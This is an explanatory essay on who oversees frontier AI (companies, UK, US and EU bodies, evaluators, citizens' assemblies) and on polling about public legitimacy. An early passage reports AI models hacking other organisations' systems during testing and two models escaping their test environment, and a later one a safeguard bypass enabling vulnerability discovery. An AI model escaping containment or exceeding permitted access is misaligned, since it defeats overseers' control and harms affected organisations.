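# Public Legitimacy of Frontier AI Oversight: Companies, Agencies, International Bodies and Citizens' Assemblies

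## Frontier AI and who could oversee it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A model is a large computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text, images and code, and "general-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions or look for weaknesses in a computer network. Overseeing frontier AI means judging whether these systems are safe enough to build and release, and acting on that judgement. The companies that make the models do most of this work themselves. Governments have taken on some of it since 2023, and scholars and campaigners want to give parts of it to international bodies or to groups of ordinary people chosen by lot. The public legitimacy of any such arrangement is the degree to which people accept the decision-makers' right to decide.

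A model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable two years later, so lawmakers who want a fixed threshold have to choose a proxy. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses computing power, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The United States uses hacking ability instead. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

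The argument over who should oversee frontier AI grew much sharper in the summer of 2026. In July and early August it emerged that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organisations' computers during testing (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 18 November a cross-party group of British MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier AI was "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks".

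Frontier AI is hard to oversee partly because the people who understand it best mostly work for the firms that sell it, and many members of the public distrust the leaders of those firms. An outside body needs access to the models, which in most countries a company is allowed to refuse. Most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, so even a British or Brazilian regulator with excellent staff would be dealing with firms beyond its borders.

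### Four tasks

"Who should oversee AI?" is really several questions, and a person can sensibly give a different answer to each. Oversight consists of four tasks.

Somebody has to decide how much risk from a frontier AI model is acceptable. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research but also make it slightly easier for an amateur to produce a biological weapon. Experts can estimate the danger, but no experiment can settle whether the benefit is worth the risk.

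Testing means finding out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Testers might ask it to write attack code, try to get past its refusals, or check whether it stays inside a sealed environment. This takes rare skills and, above all, access to the model.

Whoever decides on release compares the model's test results with the acceptable level of risk, then approves the release, refuses it or approves it with conditions. This decision can arise months before any customer sees the model, because a company can use it internally first. It is sometimes irreversible, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies.

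Enforcement is whatever makes the decision stick: inspections, compulsory reports of accidents, fines, orders to withdraw a product.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British arrangements, covering all four tasks. Britain has no agreed definition of acceptable harm. Officials have no legal right of access to models, and nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims. Developers need not produce safety evidence before releasing a model. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model, and companies have no duty to report incidents. On the first task, the committee said that decisions about what risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It did not make the same claim for testing, where it wanted to protect specialists' skills.

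The American order lets the NSA director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody with relevant expertise outside the process could then catch a mistake. The threshold only determines which models the government asks to examine, so it matters less than a release decision. The same objection would be stronger against a body that chose the acceptable level of risk and then judged its own test results against that level.

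### The companies

Self-governance is oversight of AI by the companies that build it, through their own policies, boards and trusts. The usual tool is a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks.

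Such a document can have real force within the company. Executives can quickly hold back a model, order more tests or cut off a customer. But they cannot bind a competitor, and the company can rewrite its own framework. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of its contents. A company therefore sets the acceptable risk for its own models, runs the tests and decides whether to release them.

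Much depends on the companies' choices, as a speech in October 2026 by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, showed. The Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), quotes him telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He could only request this, because no British law at the time allowed him to order it, though he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

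### Public bodies in London, Washington and Brussels

An independent agency is a public regulator that is created by law and that elected politicians cannot direct day to day. Many central banks and food-safety authorities are set up this way. None of the three public bodies that do most of the work on frontier AI quite fits this description.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, is the strongest of them at testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations. But it works inside government and, in the MPs' words, "is not a regulator". It sees unreleased models because companies choose to show them. If a company declined, or released a model that the institute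 thought dangerous, the institute could do little more than advise ministers.

In October 2026 the British government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The proposal is not yet law, and the MPs' report the following month still listed the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps.

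The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Department of Commerce attributes the latest change in wording to an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in government and refers to voluntary agreements and standards. By June 2026 it had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models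 it tests before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Earlier agreements covered Anthropic and OpenAI.

It is doubtful that the centre still has any independence from politicians. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and that two White House officials had been invited about six months earlier to co-manage it. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added in November that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The same Associated Press investigation, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent leader and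 had stopped publishing its research. Most of this rests on unnamed sources, though the halt in publishing does not. That halt matters for public trust because outsiders cannot judge the centre's tests without seeing the results.

Executive Order 14409 set up a second American channel, which is also voluntary. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered frontier model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House had not published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

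The United States has no standing procedure for decisions about releasing models, but its government has intervened in one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Without a standing procedure, companies and citizens would struggle to predict when the government will intervene again.

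The EU AI Office has by far the most legal power. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so it is not a separate agency either. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), call for corrective measures, up to taking the model off the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Members of the public can complain to the office, and people who work with AI developers can report breaches confidentially.

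The office's oversight is limited partly because the Act has no licensing stage. A company can launch a model without first asking Brussels for permission, and the office's strongest powers let it intervene only in a market that the model may already have reached. The office is also small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office did start quickly, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal requests, which it sent on 24 August.

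### Outside testers

A third-party evaluator is an outside organization, private or non-profit, that tests a company's models but has no legal power over the company. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, is a prominent example. It measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own, and it reviews companies' claims about risk. Companies decide whether to give METR access, and their agreements with it can limit what it sees and what it may publish. METR can embarrass a company by publishing a critical report, but it has no power to keep a model off the market.

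Opinion polls often don't distinguish evaluators of this kind from independent agencies. Someone who says yes to "testing by independent experts" may have in mind METR or a state regulator with inspectors and the power to fine. "Independent" also means something different for each. A regulator needs distance from politicians as well as from industry, while the main concern about an evaluator is usually that it depends on the companies for access and sometimes for money. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, partly because they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

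### International bodies and citizens' assemblies

International bodies are organisations or standing forums through which many governments act together. So far, governments have mostly discussed frontier AI rather than set up organisations to oversee it. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, and groups of governments and companies signed declarations on AI safety that year. These declarations are political commitments and do not create an inspector who could enter a laboratory or a court that could fine a developer. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the MPs' committee is collecting evidence on how the country could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

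A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Researchers call this broader type of body a mini-public. In autumn 2026, an assembly of about 65 Brussels residents met at the regional government's invitation to discuss responsible and sustainable digital technology, with specialists from an AI institute among their advisers, according to Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*. The topic was close to frontier AI oversight but was not frontier models themselves. The assembly's recommendations go to the regional government, which can reject them.

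Two larger plans are still only proposals. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for a worldwide assembly, independent of both the companies and national governments, to set the pace of frontier AI development. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies part of international talks such as the UN dialogue.

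### Who does what today

The division of tasks in early December 2026 looks like this:

| Overseer | Deciding acceptable risk | Testing models | Deciding on release | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Yes, each for its own models | Yes | Yes | Only within the company and over its customers |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes, if companies agree | No | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | No | Yes, if companies agree | No | No |
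| Rest of the US executive | Sets a classified threshold for closer scrutiny | Yes, if companies agree | No licensing, but has had one model suspended | No standing system |
| EU AI Office | Judges whether companies meet the AI Act's duties | Yes, and can require access | No prior approval, but can have a model withdrawn | Yes, including fines |
| METR (third-party evaluator) | No | Yes, if companies agree | No | No |
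| International bodies | Non-binding declarations | No | No | No |
| Citizens' assemblies | Recommendations only | No | No | No |

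## What it means for the public to regard an overseer as legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body has the right to decide and that they should therefore accept its decisions, even unwelcome ones. No public body yet licenses frontier models before their release. One that did would sooner or later refuse a model that many people wanted, and those people would have to decide whether to accept the refusal.

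Legitimacy matters most when people dislike a decision, because they need no special reason to accept one they like. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2007) builds his account on this point in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*. He argues that every government has to get people to accept things that go against their interests or wishes. Many will comply without being forced if they believe they ought to. Otherwise, the government depends entirely on controls and penalties, which are expensive, and may end up repressing dissent as well.

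Normative legitimacy, by contrast, depends on whether a body has the right to decide by moral or democratic standards, whatever people believe. Surveys cannot measure it because they record only beliefs. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the concept with the biblical instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's, which imposes a duty to obey but assumes that Caesar is not a robber. The public can misjudge whether a body is legitimate in this sense, and might approve of an agency that had quietly come to serve the AI industry or resent one that was fair and lawful.

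The study of such beliefs goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who observed early in the twentieth century that rulers seldom rely on force and self-interest alone, but also encourage a belief that their authority is rightful. Weber named three grounds for this belief: long tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, and the legality of the rules under which office-holders give orders. A new AI regulator would have no tradition behind it and probably no inspiring leader, so it would depend heavily on legality. A company can also appeal to legality, but its legal right to sell a product doesn't obviously include a right to decide what risks everyone else should bear.

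The American political scientist David Easton later distinguished specific support, which is satisfaction with what the authorities have recently done, from diffuse support, which is attachment to the institution itself. Diffuse support is a reservoir of goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. It includes perceived legitimacy and some trust, which Easton treated as distinct from each other.

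Ordinary poll questions often don't show which kind of support has changed. Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) cites figures showing that average trust in the EU fell from 57 to 33 per cent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, during the financial and euro crises. The fall could mean that Europeans were unhappy with the results, or that they had stopped believing EU institutions had the right to make the rules. An AI regulator would also start with little accumulated goodwill. The EU AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so people's attitudes to it probably depend more on their opinion of the EU than on anything the office has done.

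### An agency blocks a model

Suppose an independent agency refuses to license a new model because its safeguards keep failing to stop it from writing attack code. A survey respondent who runs a small software firm had been looking forward to using the model, and had told the interviewer before the decision that she wanted it released. She might respond to the refusal in several ways.

| Her answer | What it shows |
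|---|---|
| "They got this wrong, but it was their decision to make, and the company should respect it." | Perceived legitimacy |
| "The agency's testers are honest and know their job." | Trust |
| "I've read their reasons, and they were right to block it." | Agreement with the result |
| "The agency has done well this year." | Approval of its performance |
| "Every country should license AI models." | A policy preference |
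| "The company will obey, because the fines are enormous." | An expectation of compliance |
| "Nobody gave these people the right to decide. I'd use a leaked copy." | Denial of legitimacy |

Only the first answer shows that she accepts the agency's right to decide. She may trust the testers and still think that ministers should make the decision, just as many people follow a good doctor's advice without accepting that the doctor has a right to order them into hospital. Conversely, a driver can distrust the local police and still think they are entitled to enforce the speed limit.

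Her change of mind in the third answer shows that the agency can be persuasive, but it shows little about what she'll do when the agency fails to persuade her. We would learn even less about that from a respondent who had opposed the model from the start.

She could accept a decision and still contest it by writing to her MP, supporting the company's appeal in court, or voting for a party that promises to change the law. She could also accept the agency's right to test models while denying that it should choose the acceptable level of risk. Legitimacy is, as Scharpf puts it elsewhere, a "relational concept", not a fixed property of an institution, so it makes sense to ask who accepts which decisions from whom.

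People's behaviour may matter more than what they say. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in Times Higher Education's interview *Onora O'Neill*, notes that people may say they distrust hospital consultants and yet want their operations, and get cross about delays. Scharpf has the same worry about survey answers, but behaviour is also hard to interpret, because someone who obeys may believe in the rule or may just fear the penalty. The best behavioural evidence therefore comes from situations where people could easily disobey and probably wouldn't be caught, such as when they could download a leaked model at home.

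Scharpf's work on the EU suggests why public acceptance of AI oversight matters even though licensing decisions bind companies and ordinary people seldom have to obey them. National governments carry out nearly all EU law and face the voters' anger over it. During the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease"), which Scharpf thinks the EU badly mishandled, national governments had to slaughter healthy cattle. Germany committed to destroying 400,000 animals but killed only 80,000, after violent protests and some recovery in the beef market, and two national ministers resigned. People who had no direct dealings with Brussels helped to undo much of a policy. Users angry about a blocked model could likewise press ministers to overrule the agency, or move to a foreign service that never applied for a licence.

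### Input, throughput and output

People might believe that an agency has the right to decide for various reasons, which political scientists usually sort into three groups. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, takes two of these from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, who have reason to obey because the decisions come from their own preferences. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, who have reason to obey because the government solves problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Scharpf includes protection against abuse in output legitimacy, so courts and constitutional rights contribute to it as well as results.

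The third group concerns the process between input and output. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this throughput legitimacy and judges it by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. Input is about who has a say, throughput about how the decision is made, and output about how well it turns out. Scharpf and Schmidt devised these mainly as standards for judging institutions, but survey researchers have since treated them as beliefs that can be measured separately. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, did this when they studied how Europeans would view the use of AI in EU decisions.

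Input legitimacy for a body that licenses AI models would come from a parliament that voted for its powers, from elected ministers who set the acceptable level of risk, or perhaps from a citizens' assembly that advised them. Deciding whose preferences count is difficult. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could have democratic backing in Germany and still affect unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. An American licence for a frontier model would similarly affect people in Kenya and Brazil.

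Throughput legitimacy would depend on whether the body routinely publishes its criteria, explains its refusals and listens to outside scientists as well as developers, and on whether a court or a parliamentary committee can hold its officials to account. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, warn against treating such standards as a checklist, because they can conflict. Opening up a consultation, for instance, may mostly bring in more businesses.

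Transparency is particularly difficult for an AI regulator, since a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence transparency and public decision making*, a paper summarised by The Living Library, argues that giving the justification for a decision may be enough to support perceived legitimacy, without the harms of full disclosure. The paper is about public decisions that use AI, so applying it to a regulator is a guess, though a reasonable one. The regulator could explain that a model failed its biological tests and keep the successful prompts secret.

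A regulator would earn output legitimacy by keeping dangerous models off the market while letting useful ones through, but the public would find it hard to tell whether it had done so. If no disaster happens, the regulator may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger, whereas people readily notice when a popular product arrives six months late. Schmidt and Wood think a good process is especially important where results are unclear in the short term, as they surely are in AI safety.

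Schmidt argues that good results can make up for a lack of participation, and participation can make up for mediocre results, but a good process can't make up for the lack of both. A corrupt, incompetent or biased process, however, discredits everything else. If this is right, a secret payment from a developer could ruin a licensing body's reputation even if every model it approved was safe. Schmidt's conclusions, drawn from political theory and the history of the EU, are plausible, but experiments are needed to measure how far a fair process makes people more willing to accept an unwelcome result.

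### Trust in the trustworthy

In her talk *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill (2013) says the aim should be "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy". On this view, an agency that simply tries to make people trust it more has the wrong aim. People can trust a body that isn't trustworthy, because trust is their own attitude and trustworthiness is a quality of whoever they rely on. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him and would have been better off trusting him less. In the accompanying text, *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill says that trust is well placed where the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand.

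A high trust score therefore isn't necessarily good news, because people can trust an evaluator that approves models without testing them properly. Distrust can also be well or badly placed, as a Political Quarterly blog post on trust in politicians observes. Polls can't show whether trust or distrust is deserved, so someone has to examine the evaluator's staff, its access to models and the mistakes it has missed.

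The political scientists Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti apply a similar argument to AI. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, a 2025 conference paper, they criticise research that looks for "levers" to raise citizens' trust in AI without asking whether the systems deserve it. They call the likely result "manufactured trust". They also oppose blanket distrust, which can make government less effective, but they think some scepticism keeps institutions fair and accountable. Their 2026 article *Worthy of Trust?* argues for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the evidence. According to *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), Busuioc and Maggetti want this trust to rest on vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness.

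Busuioc and Maggetti's conference paper is mainly about AI systems that governments use, but its argument applies at least as well to the overseers of AI. An agency can raise trust with a good press office, whether its testing is excellent or hopeless. Calibrated trust would require it to publish potentially embarrassing information, such as dangerous behaviour its tests missed. Its trust score might well fall for a while, but people who already knew its limits would have less reason to feel deceived after an accident.

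### Are good results enough?

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that competence, honesty and good results do not by themselves give an overseer the right to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they object that people often treat AI governance as a set of tools for getting good outcomes and avoiding bad ones. They accept that outcomes matter but think this view is liable to overlook procedure. They assume that political legitimacy needs at least a "democratic minimum", and conclude that much existing global AI governance lacks important properties that legitimacy requires.

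The argument assumes the democratic minimum, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts it. Erman and Furendal give a reason to accept it in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025): AI affects everyone, so its development should arguably be under democratic control. They add that the details depend on why we value democracy. Their 2026 handbook chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, warns that control by a few powerful states and corporations could entrench global inequalities, and favours binding law over voluntary commitments. Their paper *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* grants that companies may add accountability and transparency, but denies that they currently have the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

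Scharpf's later work suggests an objection. In a German essay looking back on his distinction, he reports that some colleagues thought it undemocratic to rank output arguments equally with input ones. He would now put output first, because he argues that political authority exists to achieve goals and solve problems that people can't manage alone, through voluntary cooperation or through the market. Preventing an AI catastrophe seems to be such a problem, and if a regulator failed to prevent one, its democratic credentials would be little comfort. Democracies also already leave many decisions to unelected specialists. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, cite Scharpf's list of accepted examples, which includes central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration.

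This objection is strong on testing, since nobody should vote on whether a model can write working attack code. It is weaker on the acceptable level of risk, which no test can settle. Until someone has chosen that level, nobody can say which results count as good, so output legitimacy needs some public input from the start. Erman and Furendal's argument is therefore strongest for the choice of risk level, and Scharpf's for the technical work that follows.

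But all of this concerns normative legitimacy. The public may care much less about democratic procedure than Erman and Furendal do, or much more than Scharpf does.

### What people's beliefs depend on

In their review of comparative survey research, *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (2026), the communication researchers Marco Lünich and Christopher Starke find that perceptions of legitimacy depend on how transparent, fair and accountable people think the governance is, how well it performs, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. In Schmidt's terms, transparency, fairness and accountability mostly belong to throughput, while performance and distribution mostly belong to output.

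Having a say isn't on the list, which is surprising given how much theorists write about it. But Lünich and Starke find that the format of public participation shapes attitudes, and that superficial involvement risks a backlash. An agency that ran a consultation and then ignored it might do worse than one that never held one. They also say the politicisation of AI is only beginning, and they want researchers to study whether people shift from output towards input criteria as it proceeds. That question seems quite likely to become urgent after 2026, when AI became an election issue in the United States.

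The same governance can look legitimate in one place and illegitimate in another, because perceptions vary with culture, knowledge, values, and trust in institutions and in AI. Experts and the groups most affected by AI often disagree with the general public. Most of the evidence comes from Europe and North America, a bias that Lünich and Starke want to correct.

Survey findings about legitimacy may not apply directly to the oversight of AI. Erman and Furendal distinguish governance *of* AI, which means making rules for the technology, from governance *by* AI, which means letting the technology make or shape decisions. Much of the survey work is about the second. For example, in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke asked how people judge energy policy decisions that humans make with the help of AI. People who want transparency from an AI system that helps to ration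 gas probably also want it from an agency that licenses AI systems, but this inference needs testing.

### What a survey would have to ask

To measure perceived legitimacy, a survey would first have to name a body and a task, so that nobody confuses a regulator with an outside evaluator. It would then need to find out what result the respondent wants, present a decision that goes the other way, and ask questions such as these:

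- Did this agency have the right to make the decision, whether or not you agree with it?
- Should the company obey it while any appeal is under way?
- Would you want the government to overrule the agency?
- If you could easily get hold of the model anyway, would you use it?

Researchers could randomly assign each survey respondent to read that the agency approved the model or that it blocked it. If people who wanted the model accept the agency's right to decide almost as readily after a refusal as after an approval, their acceptance can't just be pleasure at the result. Researchers also need separate questions about trust, covering the agency's competence and honesty, because trust may be one of the causes of legitimacy. *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes* (Verhoest, Maggetti and colleagues, 2025) treats trust this way, and a survey that used one question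 for both couldn't test whether that is right.

Most AI pollsters ask people whether they are worried, whom they trust, or whether they want more regulation, but not whether they would accept an overseer's decisions. Even very large academic surveys can omit this question. Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, whom interviewers had asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. About 47 per cent gave a favourable answer, 35 per cent gave an unfavourable one, and 12 per cent had not heard of AI. People in any of these groups might or might not accept a regulator's refusal to license a model.

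## What people say when asked who should oversee AI

Since 2025, several pollsters have shown people a list of possible overseers and asked them to choose. Their results appear to conflict, mostly because they asked different questions. In an American poll from October 2026, independent experts came first and AI companies far behind, while in another from April the companies came first. People can hold a company responsible for the safety of its models without wanting it to make the final decisions.

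The October figures come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator, an American polling project, asked people to pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry got 48 per cent. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and much of the American food supply, got 33 per cent. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, each got 21 per cent. Another 17 per cent trusted nobody on the list.

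People could pick up to three bodies, so the 21 per cent who picked AI companies don't necessarily want companies to govern themselves. Some of them may well trust independent experts more. The format also makes the top choice look more popular than it is. Slightly more than half of Americans didn't pick independent experts, and two-thirds didn't pick the new agency.

In April 2026 the polling firm Verasight published *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?*, a survey of 2,840 registered voters. It asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, and this time people could choose only one answer. Companies got 43 per cent, the government 28 per cent, an independent third-party body 26 per cent and "other" 4 per cent. Democrats, Republicans and independents all put companies first, in almost equal proportions. Answers varied more by age and political engagement.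 Among voters under 30, 47 per cent named companies. People who vote in primary elections were less likely than those who don't to name companies (37 against 46 per cent) and more likely to name a third-party body (31 against 23 per cent).

### Responsible for safety, but not in charge

At least three-quarters of the voters in the April survey who held companies primarily responsible for safety also wanted the government to regulate them, so the result should not be read as a vote for self-governance. Among all voters surveyed, 57 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, 34 per cent wanted some regulation, and 9 per cent preferred a minimum. Even if everyone who preferred a minimum was among the 43 per cent who named companies, they would make up less than a quarter of that group, and the rest would have wanted at least some regulation.

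That combination makes sense. Most people would say that an airline is responsible for flying its passengers safely, and would also want an aviation authority to be able to ground its planes. "Responsible" can mean having a duty to take care, deserving blame when things go wrong, or having the authority to decide. If a poll question doesn't specify which meaning is intended, the results will mix answers based on all three.

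The polling company YouGov separated blame from authority more cleanly in Britain. After reports that AI systems had got into other organisations' computers during testing, it asked who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. The company that built and deployed the system got 56 per cent, the individual researchers or engineers 14 per cent, the government or regulators 8 per cent, and the company whose computers the AI had entered 7 per cent. It then asked which rules should be in place to prevent them:

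| Rule | Support in Britain |
|---|---|
| Legal liability for damage that a company's AI causes | 64% |
| Stricter government regulation of testing | 61% |
| Independent third-party audits before deployment | 42% |
| Industry self-regulation and voluntary codes | 24% |

The British public blamed companies and wanted someone else to handle enforcement. These views are compatible, since blaming a company is, if anything, a reason to supervise it.

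### The government blocks two models

In June 2026, Americans could judge an overseer's authority by a real case instead of the usual hypothetical one. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had unveiled only days before. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported that the government cited national security and that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans.

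In *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Anthropic attributes the ban to a discovery by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud supplier. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. The ban lasted less than three weeks. On 30 June Anthropic said that Fable 5 was widely available again, while Mythos 5 returned only to a group of government-approved American organisations. By then OpenAI had also limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request.

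Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June, while the ban was still in force. Asked who should have final authority in a dispute over AI safety, 49 per cent chose the US government and 15 per cent the AI companies. Democrats (53 per cent) and Republicans (52 per cent) were almost equally willing to give the government the final say, even though a Republican administration was using that power at the time. The government's lead was smaller when Verasight asked whether people trusted it or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models, with 30 per cent choosing the government and 14 per cent Anthropic.

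About three times as many Americans would give the last word to the government as to the companies, though the government's share, 49 per cent, fell just short of a majority. On who is the better judge of safety, only 30 per cent trust the government more than Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. At least 19 per cent of Americans would therefore give the government the last word without trusting it more than Anthropic to judge safety.

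The question about final authority comes closest of any in these polls to measuring perceived legitimacy, because it specifies a body, a task and a conflict. But Verasight's published results don't show which respondents wanted the two models back, so some of the 49 per cent may only have been agreeing with the outcome.

### One proposal at a time

In the same June survey, 81 per cent of Americans supported giving the government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. That is 32 points more than the share who said the government should have the final say, though both questions are about whether it can overrule a company.

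One reason is that the blocking question describes a system that somebody has already found to be risky, and few people want risky systems on the market. In a real dispute, such as the one over Fable 5, the parties disagree about whether the risk is serious enough to justify blocking the system, and a question about final authority makes people think about that disagreement. The blocking question also gives no alternative to the government. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and this habit inflates support for any proposal presented without an alternative.

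Stand-alone questions also can't show how people rank the overseers, because one person can say yes to all of them. Alongside the 81 per cent who supported a government power to block, 89 per cent of Americans told Verasight that independent third parties should have to review the most powerful models, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety tests.

The best-known British figure has the same weakness. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a poll of 1,928 adults that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, ran in late 2025. In it, 89 per cent thought it important that AI is regulated independently, and only 1 per cent thought it not at all important. Respondents who disagreed could only rate independence as less important, and hardly anyone has a reason to do that. They did not have to choose between an independent agency and a minister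 answerable to Parliament, which is the choice the British government faces.

In the Ada Lovelace poll, 84 per cent also worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. These people seem to want an overseer that is independent of both companies and ministers, although they might change their minds if an independent agency made a decision they hated and no politician could reverse it.

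Small changes in wording can change answers considerably, as an experiment in the June survey showed. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It told a random half of the respondents that the idea was Senator Bernie Sanders's and didn't name him to the rest. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it. Among Republicans, it was 59 per cent without his name and 48 per cent with it. Because the groups were chosen at random, the name must have caused most of the difference. A question about "the US government" probably brings the current president to mind in much the same way, so the results may change after an election.

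### Who is on the list

People can also choose only from the options a pollster gives them. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report on a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Gallup asked separately about two oversight tasks and let people give more than one answer.

| Who should do it? | Write the rules | Test systems before release |
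|---|---|---|
| US government | 54% | 48% |
| Companies, working together | 53% | Not reported |
| Each company for itself | 16% | 37% |
| Independent experts | Not reported | 72% |

Independent experts were by far the most popular choice for testing. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the shares add up to 157 per cent, and at least a fifth of Americans must have wanted both the experts and the government to do the testing. On writing the rules, a majority accepted shared industry standards, perhaps because they value the companies' knowledge, but few would let a company write its own rules. Polls that list only "AI companies" as an option, as Navigator's did, don't distinguish between shared standards and company self-regulation.

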